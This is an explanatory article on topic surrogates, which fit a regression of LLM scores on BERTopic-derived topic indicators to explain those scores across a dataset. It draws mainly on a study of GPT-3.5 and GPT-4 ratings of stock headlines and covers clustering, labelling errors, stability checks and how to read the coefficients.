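# Topic models as surrogates for explaining large language model outputs across a text dataset

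## The problem of explaining many outputs at once

A topic surrogate is a simple statistical model, usually a linear regression, that uses the topics of documents to predict the scores a large language model (LLM) gives them. An LLM is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, but users can also prompt it to judge a text, for example by rating a news story as good or bad for a company or flagging a message as harmful. Researchers fit topic surrogates to find out what influences these judgements across a whole dataset. The approach combines surrogate modelling, from machine learning, with topic modelling, from text analysis. Its main published use is in finance, where Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, applied it to the scores that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to stock-market headlines.

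Outputs need to be explained together when there are too many to read one by one. Lopez-Lira and Tang had the models rate each headline as positive, neutral or negative for the company's stock and explain the rating. A reader can check whether one headline fits its score and explanation, but roughly 40,000 headlines were left over just from those that fitted no topic. At ten seconds each, 100,000 headlines would take about 278 hours to read, or seven working weeks, and reading the explanations would add to that. The reader would still have only impressions, rather than an estimate of how much a lawsuit or a share buyback moves the score.

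A score alone also doesn't show what it was based on. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) criticizes LLMs that grade research papers for returning one number per paper, when a decision-maker would want to know how much of that number came from rigour and how much from novelty.

### One output, or all of them

A local explanation accounts for a single output. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an LLM that screens messages for harm and wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off some fish that the user is cooking. The paper's method traces the verdict to the words "cut off". This may explain the one verdict, but only a description of many verdicts could show whether the LLM misjudges cooking questions in general or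 violent verbs wherever they occur. A description of the LLM's behaviour over a whole dataset is called a global explanation.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that building a global explanation from one local explanation per data point soon produces hundreds or thousands of them, which again overwhelms the user. They therefore keep only a small subset, and for many of the problems they tried, as few as five simple models could stand in for the full set. They also explain that global explanations are hard to produce because an exact description of a model that computes a complicated function may have to be as complicated as the function.

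So any readable global explanation leaves something out. Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, in the chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, says that global methods describe a model's average behaviour. A topic surrogate leaves out whatever distinguishes two documents on the same topic, so it can be wrong about a particular headline on buybacks even when it is right about buyback headlines as a group.

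### Behaviour and internal computation

An explanation can also address either a model's behaviour or its internal computation. A behavioural explanation relates inputs to outputs, for example by describing which kinds of text receive which scores. An explanation of internal computation describes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on its way from text to answer. Topic surrogates explain only behaviour. They require only the documents and the scores, so they can be used on commercial models whose owners keep the internals private.

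However, a behavioural account cannot distinguish between two models that reach the same scores in different ways. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) describes a local surrogate method that shares this limit. The method asks an LLM to classify a text and list the factors behind its answer, with a weight for each. It then alters the weights slightly, queries the LLM again many times, and fits a linear model that links the weights to the probabilities the LLM reports. The coefficients show which of the stated factors the answer responds to. Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as the mechanism that produces the answer, and the same caution applies to a regression on topics. Given this limit, how much a well-fitting surrogate can explain is contested.

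According to lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024), an explanation may use a different representation from the one the model uses. For example, a model may run on long vectors of numbers while its explanation refers to words. Someone studying an LLM from the outside can therefore ask whether headlines about lawsuits get low scores without first showing that the LLM contains a unit for "lawsuits".

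### The basic terms, with an example

An LLM score is the number or category that an LLM assigns to a document when a user prompts it for a judgement. In the stock-news case, it is +1, 0 or −1. A topic is a group of documents, or a weighted list of words, that a topic model treats as sharing a theme. A topic indicator equals 1 if a document belongs to the topic and 0 otherwise. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to predict the outputs of a complex one.

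Take twelve invented headlines. Four announce share buybacks, and the LLM scores them +1, +1, +1 and 0. Four report lawsuits and receive −1, −1, −1 and 0. The topic model leaves the last four unclassified, and they receive +1, 0, 0 and −1. A linear regression of the scores on the two topic indicators gives

$$\text{predicted score} = 0 + 0.75 \times \text{buyback} - 0.75 \times \text{lawsuit}.$$

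This one line is the surrogate. It predicts 0.75 for every buyback headline, −0.75 for every lawsuit headline and 0 for the unclassified headlines, which is the average for that group. Someone who had never seen the headlines could tell from it that the LLM scores buyback headlines higher and lawsuit headlines lower than the rest, and by about how much.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the LLM's scores. A common measure is R-squared, the share of the variance in the scores that the surrogate accounts for, which is 0.56 here. The remaining 44 per cent is variation within the groups. Perhaps the buyback headline that scored 0 also mentioned a cut in the profit forecast, which a surrogate with only two topics cannot represent. The calculation does not use stock prices, so fidelity would still be 0.56 if the LLM were wrong about every headline.

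### Where surrogates come from

Researchers have separated fidelity from correctness since at least the 1990s, when neural networks had begun to outperform more readable models and researchers wanted to know what the networks had learned. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, to a trained network's classifications. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's labels. It then grows the tree one question at a time, always expanding the branch with the most room to improve the tree's match to the network. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples in the lower branches, so TREPAN generates new inputs that fit the branch and has the network classify those too. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees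 at 15 questions so that people could read them.

They defined accuracy as the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree agrees with the network. On four datasets, fidelity ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent. A tree can match the correct answers more often than it matches the network's. On the dataset with the lowest fidelity, which concerned a type of DNA sequence called a promoter, the tree classified 87.6 per cent of the test examples correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7 per cent.

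TREPAN treated the network as a black box that answers queries, and Craven and Shavlik observed that it would work just as well on other opaque systems. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports an early financial application, in which a TREPAN tree matched the accuracy of a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that many call the general idea "model distillation", while Molnar's textbook lists it as the global surrogate, a simpler model that replaces the original for interpretation. Lopez-Lira and Tang take their account of surrogate modelling from Molnar.

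### Why the features have to be topics

Craven and Shavlik worked with data that was already in columns. Their heart-disease dataset had 13 features for each patient, and a question about one of them makes sense to a doctor. A headline has no columns, so the analyst must create features before fitting a surrogate, and the surrogate is only as readable as those features.

Words are the obvious candidates. A "bag of words" gives every word in the vocabulary its own column and counts how often each document contains it. A variant called TF-IDF gives less weight to words that appear in most documents. Either way, there are thousands of columns, nearly all of them zero for any one headline. Lopez-Lira and Tang concede that a regression on such columns might pick out important words, but they expect it to miss concepts broader than individual words. For instance, "buyback", "repurchase" and "repurchases"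 would each get a separate coefficient, and the reader would have to work out that the three belong together. Cong and Liang, in *Textual Factors*, a draft of July 2018, point out that a representation with one slot per word is sparse and noisy and doesn't capture similarity between words.

Embeddings solve the similarity problem but make a regression hard to interpret. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for a word or a text so that items with similar meanings lie close together. Economists now use embeddings routinely, according to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), and a regression on them may well predict LLM scores better than one on topics. But a person can't interpret a coefficient on the 212th coordinate, because no single coordinate has to correspond to anything a person would name.

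Topics are a compromise between the two. The analyst uses embeddings to group similar texts and shows the reader only the groups. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* offers some theoretical support for this approach. If a topic model reasonably approximates how the texts arose, then k-means clustering, a standard method that groups points around a set of centres, recovers groups of documents with similar mixtures of topics. This condition matters because real text follows a topic model only roughly.

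The version that led to topic surrogates came from finance. Cong and Liang's draft clusters words by their embeddings and runs a topic model over the clusters to produce "textual factors", each of which is a set of words with their relative frequencies. Every document then receives a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly it draws on that theme. One of the uses the draft proposes for the loadings is to interpret a variable that did not come from text. Cong and Liang's example is the three factors that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French introduced to explain stock returns. Regressing these on the textual factors shows which themes move with them. *Textual Factors*, the later working paper by Cong, Liang and colleagues (2024), keeps this use as one of the three main applications.

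This approach extends easily to LLMs. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang used the LLM's score as the variable to interpret. They also switched to BERTopic, a more recent tool, to generate the topics, and replaced graded loadings with topic indicators, so that a headline is either about share repurchases or it is not. This loses detail for headlines that touch on two themes, but it makes each coefficient much easier to describe.

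### The steps in order

Lopez-Lira and Tang describe their method as two steps, the surrogate and then the topic model. Counting five steps is clearer, because the topics must exist before the regression can run and a careful analysis includes some checking afterwards.

1. Collect the scores. The analyst runs the LLM over every document with the same prompt and stores the results. The quantity to explain can also be the difference between two LLMs' scores, or a performance measure that records how right each score was.
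2. Make the topics. A topic model sorts the documents by their text alone, without using the scores, and the analyst codes the result as topic indicators. The text can be the documents themselves or the explanations the LLM wrote about them.
3. Regress the scores on the indicators. Each coefficient estimates how much higher or lower the LLM scores a topic than it scores the unclassified documents.
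4. Measure the fit, preferably out of sample, meaning on documents that played no part in building the topics or fitting the regression.
5. Test the reading. A negative coefficient on lawsuits suggests that the LLM marks lawsuits down, but headlines about lawsuits may also share a gloomy vocabulary or come mostly from small firms. The analyst can read a sample from the topic, or change the wording of some documents and have the LLM score them again.

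Lopez-Lira and Tang ran separate regressions on topics from the headlines and topics from the explanations, and found very similar themes in both. The similarity is some evidence that the themes are not an accident of one text source, but it does not establish that they cause the scores.

### Two ideas with similar names

Researchers also use LLMs to produce topics, as in TopicGPT (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2024), a framework that does topic modelling by prompting an LLM. TopicGPT uses the LLM to study a collection of documents, whereas a topic surrogate is used to study the LLM's own scores. An analyst could use an LLM for the second of the five steps, but if the same LLM supplies both the topics and the scores, the explanation will already reflect how that LLM divides up the material.

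The other idea is a theory about what LLMs learn. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, argue that a model trained to predict the next word ends up inferring the topics of a document, even though nobody asks it to. Their argument rests on a theorem about exchangeable sequences, those whose probability stays the same when the order of the items changes. For such a sequence of words,

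$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta,$$

where θ stands for the hidden source of the words, such as a mixture of topics. The left side is next-word prediction. The right side is a two-part procedure: infer the topics from the words so far, then predict the next word from the topics. Since the two sides are equal, a model that does the first well is implicitly doing the second. Real sentences are not exchangeable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but they think the assumption reasonable for topics, which depend little on word order.

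They tested the theory on language models' internal representations. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 artificial documents from five known topics and trained a small language model on them. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to recover each document's topic mixture from the model's embedding of it. In the easiest setting, the probe identified the leading topic 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a conventional topic model. In the hardest setting, the figures were 70.5 and 79.6 per cent. They also found topic information in GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which were trained on natural text.

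These results are about what a model encodes, whereas a topic surrogate shows what the model's scores vary with. An LLM could represent the topic of every headline and still base its scores on tone. Its scores could also follow topics closely because each topic has its own typical vocabulary and the LLM responds to the words. A high R-squared in a topic regression is therefore not evidence for the theory, and the theory could be true even if the R-squared were low.

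## Turning documents into topic indicators

If the topic model splits buyback headlines into two groups, the regression returns two buyback coefficients, and if it mixes buybacks with dividends, no coefficient is specific to buybacks. Lopez-Lira and Tang made their groups with BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022), which embeds the documents, clusters the embeddings and picks words to describe each cluster. These steps are separate, so a user can swap one and keep the rest.

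Lopez-Lira and Tang kept only headlines with non-neutral GPT scores, which left 87,699 for the topic model in the stock-news analysis. A type of news that GPT nearly always rated neutral could therefore be missing from the topics or look rarer than it is.

### From headlines to clusters

BERTopic begins by computing an embedding of each headline. Lopez-Lira and Tang used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, freely available model that turns a sentence into 384 numbers. Two headlines about the same company may have similar embeddings even if one is about a dividend and the other about a lawsuit, because both contain the company's name.

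The next step reduces the number of dimensions in the embeddings, because clustering depends on a contrast between near and far points. As *The Sustainable Development Goals and Aerospace Engineering* (2022) explains, the distance from a point to its closest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest in high dimensions. BERTopic usually reduces the dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps linked points together. Lopez-Lira and Tang reduced the embeddings to 5 dimensions, with 15 neighbours per headline and a minimum distance of zero. More neighbours would favour broad structure over small local groupings. A minimum distance of zero lets near-identical headlines pack tightly together, which makes dense groups easier to find.

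HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, then looks for those dense groups. As *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) describes, it first replaces ordinary distances with ones that take density into account. For two headlines $a$ and $b$, the new distance is

$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the ordinary distance and $\text{core}_k(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A headline in a sparse area has a large core distance, so the formula pushes it away from everything else. The algorithm next joins all the points into a tree with the shortest possible links and cuts the longest links first, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller branches. A branch counts as a cluster only if it has enough points, and the algorithm keeps the clusters that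 survive over a wide range of cuts. Everything else gets the label −1, for noise.

The user sets the minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. Lopez-Lira and Tang set the minimum at 100 headlines and got 60 topics. A theme that occurred in fewer than 100 headlines could not become a topic, however distinct it was.

### Keywords and labels

At this point a topic is just a list of headlines, and BERTopic describes it by finding words that are typical of it. It uses a version of TF-IDF that treats each cluster as if it were one long document. *Multi-scale Hybridized Topic Modeling* (2022) gives the formula for the weight of word $x$ in cluster $c$:

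$$W_{x,c} = f_{x,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{f_x}\right).$$

Here $f_{x,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $f_x$ is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose clusters average 20,000 words. In one of them, "company" occurs 600 times and "repurchase" 500 times, while across all clusters they occur 50,000 and 600 times. With natural logarithms, "company" scores about 202 and "repurchase" about 1,768. "Repurchase" scores higher because it rarely occurs in other clusters.

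Lopez-Lira and Tang kept BERTopic's standard ten words per topic. They also published two phrases and one representative document for each topic. The phrases came from KeyBERT, a method that picks keywords by comparing embeddings, and the document was the headline closest to the centre of the cluster.

Finally, they had GPT-4 write a label of at most four words for each topic, based on example documents and keywords. They told it to avoid generic labels such as "Earnings Announcement". They also ruled out company names, because the examples might come from only a few companies.

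The clusters are fixed before keywords and labels are chosen, so a poor keyword or label doesn't affect the coefficients or the R-squared, but it changes what readers think a coefficient refers to.

### Mixtures instead of groups

The older standard for topic modelling is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003. LDA assumes that every document is a mixture. To produce a document, one would draw a set of topic shares, and then for each word pick a topic according to the shares and a word according to the topic. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is

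$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw},$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the shares and the topics. The analyst has to choose $K$, the number of topics, beforehand.

A headline announcing record profits and a buyback might get topic shares of 0.5 for earnings, 0.4 for buybacks and 0.1 for other topics, whereas HDBSCAN would put it in one cluster or none. But a ten-word headline gives very little data for estimating dozens of shares.

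The shares cause a small difficulty in a regression. As Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, set out, a document's topic proportions lie on a simplex, which means that they are never negative and always sum to one. Take the regression

$$\text{score}_d = a + b_1\theta_{d1} + \dots + b_K\theta_{dK}.$$

Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from every $b_k$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the coefficients. The analyst must drop one share, and each remaining coefficient then compares its topic with the dropped one. If earnings is dropped, a coefficient of 0.75 on buybacks means that the prediction rises by 0.75 when a headline moves entirely from earnings to buybacks.

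Topic indicators would have the same problem if the analyst added one for the unclassified headlines, because every headline would then have exactly one indicator equal to 1. With HDBSCAN, the unclassified headlines are a natural group to leave out. LDA has no such group, and the choice of which topic to drop changes every coefficient but not the predictions.

### How fine the topics should be

Coarse topics average over differences that the LLM may respond to. The largest topic in the stock-news study, "Therapeutics Offerings and Clinical Trials", has 10,548 headlines. It assigns a single coefficient to both share offerings, which dilute existing shareholders, and successful trials, which are good news.

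Topics can also mix headlines in a subtler way, because the embeddings place headlines on the same subject together even when they report opposite news. One topic of 722 headlines has the keywords "share rise" and "share drop earnings". Another has "stock rally" and "stock rise", but its representative document reports a 20 per cent fall. An LLM could score every rise +1 and every fall −1, and the topic average might still be close to zero. The surrogate would then miss the LLM's distinction between rises and falls because its features don't capture it.

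Finer topics distinguish more subjects but leave fewer documents in each. In the stock-news study, the four largest topics hold 54 per cent of the classified headlines, while 25 of the 60 topics have fewer than 200 headlines each. If scores vary equally within topics, the average score for a topic of 100 headlines has ten times the standard error of the average for a topic of 10,000.

Topics that are too granular can also nearly duplicate one another, although Lopez-Lira and Tang regard this loss of statistical significance as the only problem with them. Their list includes "Cash Dividend Declarations" (3,514 headlines), "Declares Cash Dividend" (174) and "Regular Dividend Declarations" (126). It also has two topics labeled "Director Stock Transactions", the smaller of which appears to concern banks. When near-duplicates receive different coefficients, a reader may attribute the difference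 to the content of the news when it results only from how the headlines happened to be clustered.

The main control is the minimum cluster size, and *Does Documentation Matter?* (2024) warns that setting it too high for the number of documents groups unrelated ones together. The effect can be drastic in large collections. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied BERTopic to 270,929 Reddit documents, with a minimum that grew with the size of the collection, and set the number of topics between 10 and 15 across six runs. Five runs produced the same six clusters. The run set to 12 topics produced 12 clusters and left 14,015 documents unclassified, up from 3,956. The paper takes the five matching runs as proof of a single stable solution, but the other run shows that a different one was possible.

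The choice remains when an LLM produces the topics. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) ran TopicGPT on two thousand invented science-fiction summaries written around 16 themes, and it produced four topics. On summaries of US congressional bills, TopicGPT produced 73 topics, while the same procedure with a small Mistral model produced 317. Li and colleagues conclude that topics made by LLMs without supervision tend to be too generic for specialised text.

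### The headlines that fit nowhere

HDBSCAN left 39,721 of the 87,699 headlines (45 per cent) unclassified. *Top2Vec* (2020), which describes an earlier method that also uses HDBSCAN, explains that such documents lie in sparse areas with no prominent theme. Such high proportions are common. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN at first left out 39.7 per cent of the comments and 49.9 per cent of the posts.

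The published list of stock-news topics labels the unclassified headlines, which are the regression's reference group, "Baseline" and gives them no keywords or representative document. Headlines are in this group because they were not close enough to a hundred others, although the name suggests ordinary or neutral news. The group probably includes rare events, oddly worded versions of common ones and headlines that fall between two themes. It may well include some buyback announcements. A few hundred of these would barely change the average of so large a group, but their absence would matter more to the share-repurchase topic, whose 533 headlines would then be the conventionally worded ones.

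An analyst can also assign the unclassified documents to topics. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* moved each one to the topic with the nearest centre. Every document then has a topic, but the topics then include documents that the clustering had rejected, and a regression would again need to leave one topic out. K-means has no category for noise, and *Investigating Thematic Patterns* rejected it partly because it forced documents into clusters that did not suit them.

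The clustering settings determine how many documents are left without a topic. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) varied two HDBSCAN parameters and chose values that gave few outliers and a "reasonable" number of topics. Such choices change which documents are in the reference group, the baseline against which a surrogate measures every topic.

### When a label misleads

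Some of GPT-4's labels sit oddly with the material beneath them. These are three topics from Lopez-Lira and Tang's list.

| Label by GPT-4 | Headlines | Keywords | Representative document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Acquisition and Sales | 223 | hilton grand vacation, hilton grand | VP Corbin Jr Acquires 4047 Of Hilton Grand Vacations Inc |
| Fitness Equipment Revenue Decline | 120 | peloton, earnings | Officer Rendich Acquires 18788 Of Peloton Interactive Inc |
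| Executive Stock Transactions | 1,594 | acquires company, acquires | VP Huntley Acquires 518 Of AT&T Inc |

The hotel topic's representative document reports that a vice-president bought 4,047 shares in his employer, Hilton Grand Vacations, though a reader would take the topic to be about companies buying and selling hotels. The fitness topic's document reports an officer's purchase of shares in Peloton and does not mention revenue. Both documents have the same form as the AT&T headline, which represents an accurately labelled topic.

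One document does not prove what a whole cluster contains. The other 222 headlines in the hotel topic could include real hotel deals, and the keyword "earnings" suggests that some of the Peloton headlines do concern results. The keywords are better evidence than the documents because BERTopic draws them from more of the cluster, and in both topics they point to a company. Each cluster may be grouped by the company's name, whatever the news about it, but only reading a sample of the headlines could confirm this.

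The labelling prompt makes this kind of error likely because it bans company names. "News about Peloton" might be the right description of the fitness topic, but GPT-4 had to generalise from the company to its industry. It didn't follow the ban consistently, as the label "Early Black Friday Apple Deals" shows. The labels then carry over into the findings. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on "hotel acquisitions", but if the cluster consists mostly of insider purchases at one company, that label misdescribes GPT-4's weakness.

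The usual checks on labels might not catch the problem. In *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), two annotators compared every label written by a small Llama model with the topic's keywords and found many that needed tidying, including some that began "Here is the topic label". But a label about hotels agrees well enough with a keyword about Hilton to pass this check. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) compared LLM labels for topics in Italian Supreme Court judgments with a legal expert's labels and found them close on measures of textual similarity. Such measures might also rate "hotel acquisitions" and "share purchases at a hotel company" as similar, although they are different kinds of event.

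### Whether people and LLMs can judge topics

A better test is whether someone who has understood a topic can predict which other documents belong to it. *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) ran this test on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of congressional bills. It used eight topics per dataset from each of three models: LDA, BERTopic and the neural topic model CTM. For each topic, at least four recruits read seven documents and 15 keywords and wrote a label. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well seven other documents fitted that label.

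Hoyle and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.57 on Wikipedia and 0.32 on the bills for BERTopic topics, and 0.71 and 0.31 for LDA topics. Clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories scored 0.80, so people can do the task when the groups are clear. The lower scores therefore reflect vague topics more than careless readers, though Hoyle and colleagues caution against ranking the models by alpha because it varied so much from topic to topic.

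They also compared people's ratings with the models' own estimates of which documents belonged to each topic. LDA's estimates correlated best with the ratings and BERTopic's worst, with negative correlations for several BERTopic topics. One reason they give is that BERTopic assigns each document to a single cluster, so a topic can miss relevant documents. A topic indicator would record each missed document as a 0. The problem may be milder for stock news headlines, because the test used BERTopic's default settings and longer texts, which are less likely to have only one subject.

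Good keywords don't guarantee that a topic model represents documents well. Yang and colleagues compared versions of a topic model and found that the one with the most coherent topic words often didn't represent documents best. Hoyle and colleagues found that the standard automatic score for keywords, which measures how often they occur together, had essentially no correlation with people's judgements of the topics.

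People do worse when they see only keywords. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 36 participants the 25 most probable words of five LDA topics from research papers, US Senate speeches or software forums. The reliability of their ratings was poor or moderate on 8 of the 15 topics. Participants tended to focus on a few familiar words and interpret the rest to fit. Some thought a topic from speeches of 2015 to 2017 was about the later war between Russia and Ukraine, although they knew the dates of the speeches. Someone who reads "hilton grand vacation" and thinks of hotels is similarly relying on a few familiar words.

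LLMs can stand in for one human judge, within limits. When Hoyle and colleagues gave LLMs their rating task, GPT-4o mini had a 56 per cent chance on Wikipedia, and 65 per cent on the bills, of predicting the others' ratings at least as well as a randomly chosen person. For a small Llama model, the chances were 22 and 30 per cent. However, disagreement among several people is one sign of a bad topic, and an LLM that replaces one person cannot show it. Hingmire and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate their topics from the words alone and found no significant correlation with people's judgements. The difference may be due to the weaker model or to rating topics without documents.

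### Whether another run gives the same topics

Running BERTopic twice on the same data can produce different clusters. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) traces the variation to UMAP and HDBSCAN, because the keyword step always returns the same words for the same cluster. UMAP involves randomness, which a number called the seed controls, and HDBSCAN clusters UMAP's output.

The most common measure of stability is the adjusted Rand index. It measures how consistently two runs group the same pairs of documents together or apart, corrected so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations often reach only about 0.72, though the paper is promoting a rival method. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) ran three methods three times each on 12,747 posts about QAnon, with 50 topics. BERTopic scored 0.87,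 a method that prompts GPT-4o mini scored 0.53, and LDA scored 0.14.

The LDA figure is surprising, since Hingmire and colleagues and Li and colleagues both chose LDA because earlier work had found it the most stable option. The index may explain part of the gap. It requires one topic per document, so a document that LDA splits almost evenly between two topics can switch from one to the other after a tiny change in its shares. The number of topics also matters. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that the seed affected LDA most with 5 topics and least with 200. Stability on one dataset is a poor guide to stability on another, so an analyst has to test it on the documents at hand.

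*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared each topic with those from runs with five other random seeds. It flagged topics that failed to reappear, but not those that had only split or merged. A dividend topic that sometimes splits into three would therefore pass, while a cluster that formed once by chance would be flagged.

Individual topics can also change without affecting the conclusion an analyst draws from them. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025), a study of mathematical research, built four topic models with minimum topic sizes from 10 to 25 papers. The number of topics ranged from 1,164 to 2,953, but the main finding, about how a topic's popularity relates to its network of collaborators, held in all four. An analyst using a topic surrogate could run a similar check by refitting the topics with several seeds and cluster sizes and seeing whether the coefficient on, say,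 share repurchases stays similar. Lopez-Lira and Tang's appendix describes one set of settings and the 60 headline topics it produced.

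## Regressing the model's scores on topics

Once every headline has its topic indicators, the surrogate is an ordinary linear regression. For headline $i$ with LLM score $s_i$,

$$s_i = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k T_{ik} + e_i,$$

where $T_{ik}$ is 1 if the headline belongs to topic $k$ and 0 otherwise. The intercept is $a$, the coefficient on topic $k$ is $b_k$, and the error $e_i$ is whatever part of the score the topics leave over.

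Least squares picks the values of $a$ and the $b_k$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. HDBSCAN puts each headline in at most one topic, so the regression only has to find one prediction per group: $a$ for the unclassified headlines and $a + b_k$ for topic $k$. The single number with the smallest squared distance to a set of scores is their mean. It follows that

$$a = \bar{s}_0, \qquad b_k = \bar{s}_k - \bar{s}_0,$$

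where $\bar{s}_0$ is the mean score of the unclassified headlines and $\bar{s}_k$ that of topic $k$. With indicators alone, the regression is a list of group averages, written as differences from one of them.

### A hundred headlines

Suppose an LLM scores 100 headlines +1 or −1. Fifty are unclassified, 30 announce share buybacks and 20 announce reverse stock splits, in which a company merges several shares into one, usually to raise a very low share price.

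| Group | Headlines | Scored +1 | Scored −1 | Mean score | In the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.2 | intercept 0.2 |
| Share buybacks | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0.8 | coefficient +0.6 |
| Reverse stock splits | 20 | 3 | 17 | −0.7 | coefficient −0.9 |

When the scores are only +1 and −1, a mean of $m$ corresponds to a positive share of $(1+m)/2$. The LLM rates 60 per cent of the unclassified headlines and 90 per cent of the buyback headlines positive, so the buyback coefficient of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of 30 percentage points. This conversion fails if the LLM can also answer 0, because a mean of 0 could then come from twenty scores of 0 or from ten of +1 and ten of −1.

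The coefficients also depend on which headlines are in the reference group. Suppose different clustering settings moved ten of the positive unclassified headlines into a new topic. The unclassified mean would fall from 0.2 to 0, the buyback coefficient would rise to 0.8 and the reverse-split coefficient would become −0.7, even though the LLM's scores had not changed. The gap between buybacks and reverse splits would still be 1.5, so comparisons between two topics are safer than comparisons with the reference group.

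### What a control variable changes

Lopez-Lira and Tang added one control variable to the topics: the cosine similarity between each headline and GPT's explanation of its score, which measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Call the control $z$ and its coefficient $c$. The errors still average zero within every group, so the two readings become

$$a = \bar{s}_0 - c\,\bar{z}_0, \qquad b_k = (\bar{s}_k - \bar{s}_0) - c\,(\bar{z}_k - \bar{z}_0).$$

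The intercept is now the predicted score of an unclassified headline with $z = 0$, and each topic's coefficient is the difference in predicted score between a headline on that topic and an unclassified headline with the same $z$. In the example, if $c$ is 0.5 and the average similarity is 0.5 for unclassified headlines, 0.7 for buybacks and 0.6 for reverse splits, the intercept drops to −0.05, even though most unclassified headlines are positive. The coefficients become +0.5 for buybacks and −0.95 for reverse splits.

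For GPT-4's scores, the intercept is 0.298 and the coefficient on similarity is 0.535. Lopez-Lira and Tang treat the intercept as the average score of the baseline group, the unclassified headlines, which would be right if the regression didn't control for similarity. If they entered the raw similarity, 0.298 is the predicted score for an unclassified headline with zero similarity to its own explanation, which must be rare. If the unclassified headlines had an average similarity of 0.6, for example, their mean score would be about 0.62. Subtracting the group's average similarity from the variable before running the regression would make the intercept equal the group's average score.

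The similarity control also depends on the LLM's explanation, which the model writes after giving its score. If GPT-4 tends to repeat buyback headlines almost word for word in its explanations, this control will absorb some of the difference that would otherwise appear in the buyback coefficient.

With firm fixed effects, which give every company its own intercept, a topic coefficient would describe how headlines on that topic differ from other headlines about the same company. Lopez-Lira and Tang left out firm and date effects to make the results easier to interpret, though they used both when they regressed stock returns on GPT's scores. Firm effects would be a good check on the "hotel" topic, which HDBSCAN may have built around the name of one company. If GPT-4 scores all news about that company alike, the topic's coefficient should shrink towards zero.

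### Scores, performance and differences

The dependent variable can be something other than the score. Lopez-Lira and Tang also used performance, which they measured as the score multiplied by the next day's return in per cent, and the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in either score or performance. These are some of their coefficients for headline topics, with performance in percentage points.

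| Topic | GPT-4 score | GPT-3.5 score | Difference | GPT-4 performance | GPT-3.5 performance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share repurchases | 0.498 | 0.600 | −0.103 | 1.097 | 1.193 | −0.096 |
| Convertible notes | 0.443 | −0.164 | 0.608 | −0.530 | −0.129 | −0.401 |
| Reverse stock splits | −1.137 | −0.447 | −0.690 | 4.545 | 1.310 | 3.235 |
| Cloud partnerships | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.010 | −0.111 | 0.043 | −0.154 |
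| Executive transactions | −0.224 | −0.197 | −0.027 | −0.165 | −0.062 | −0.104 |

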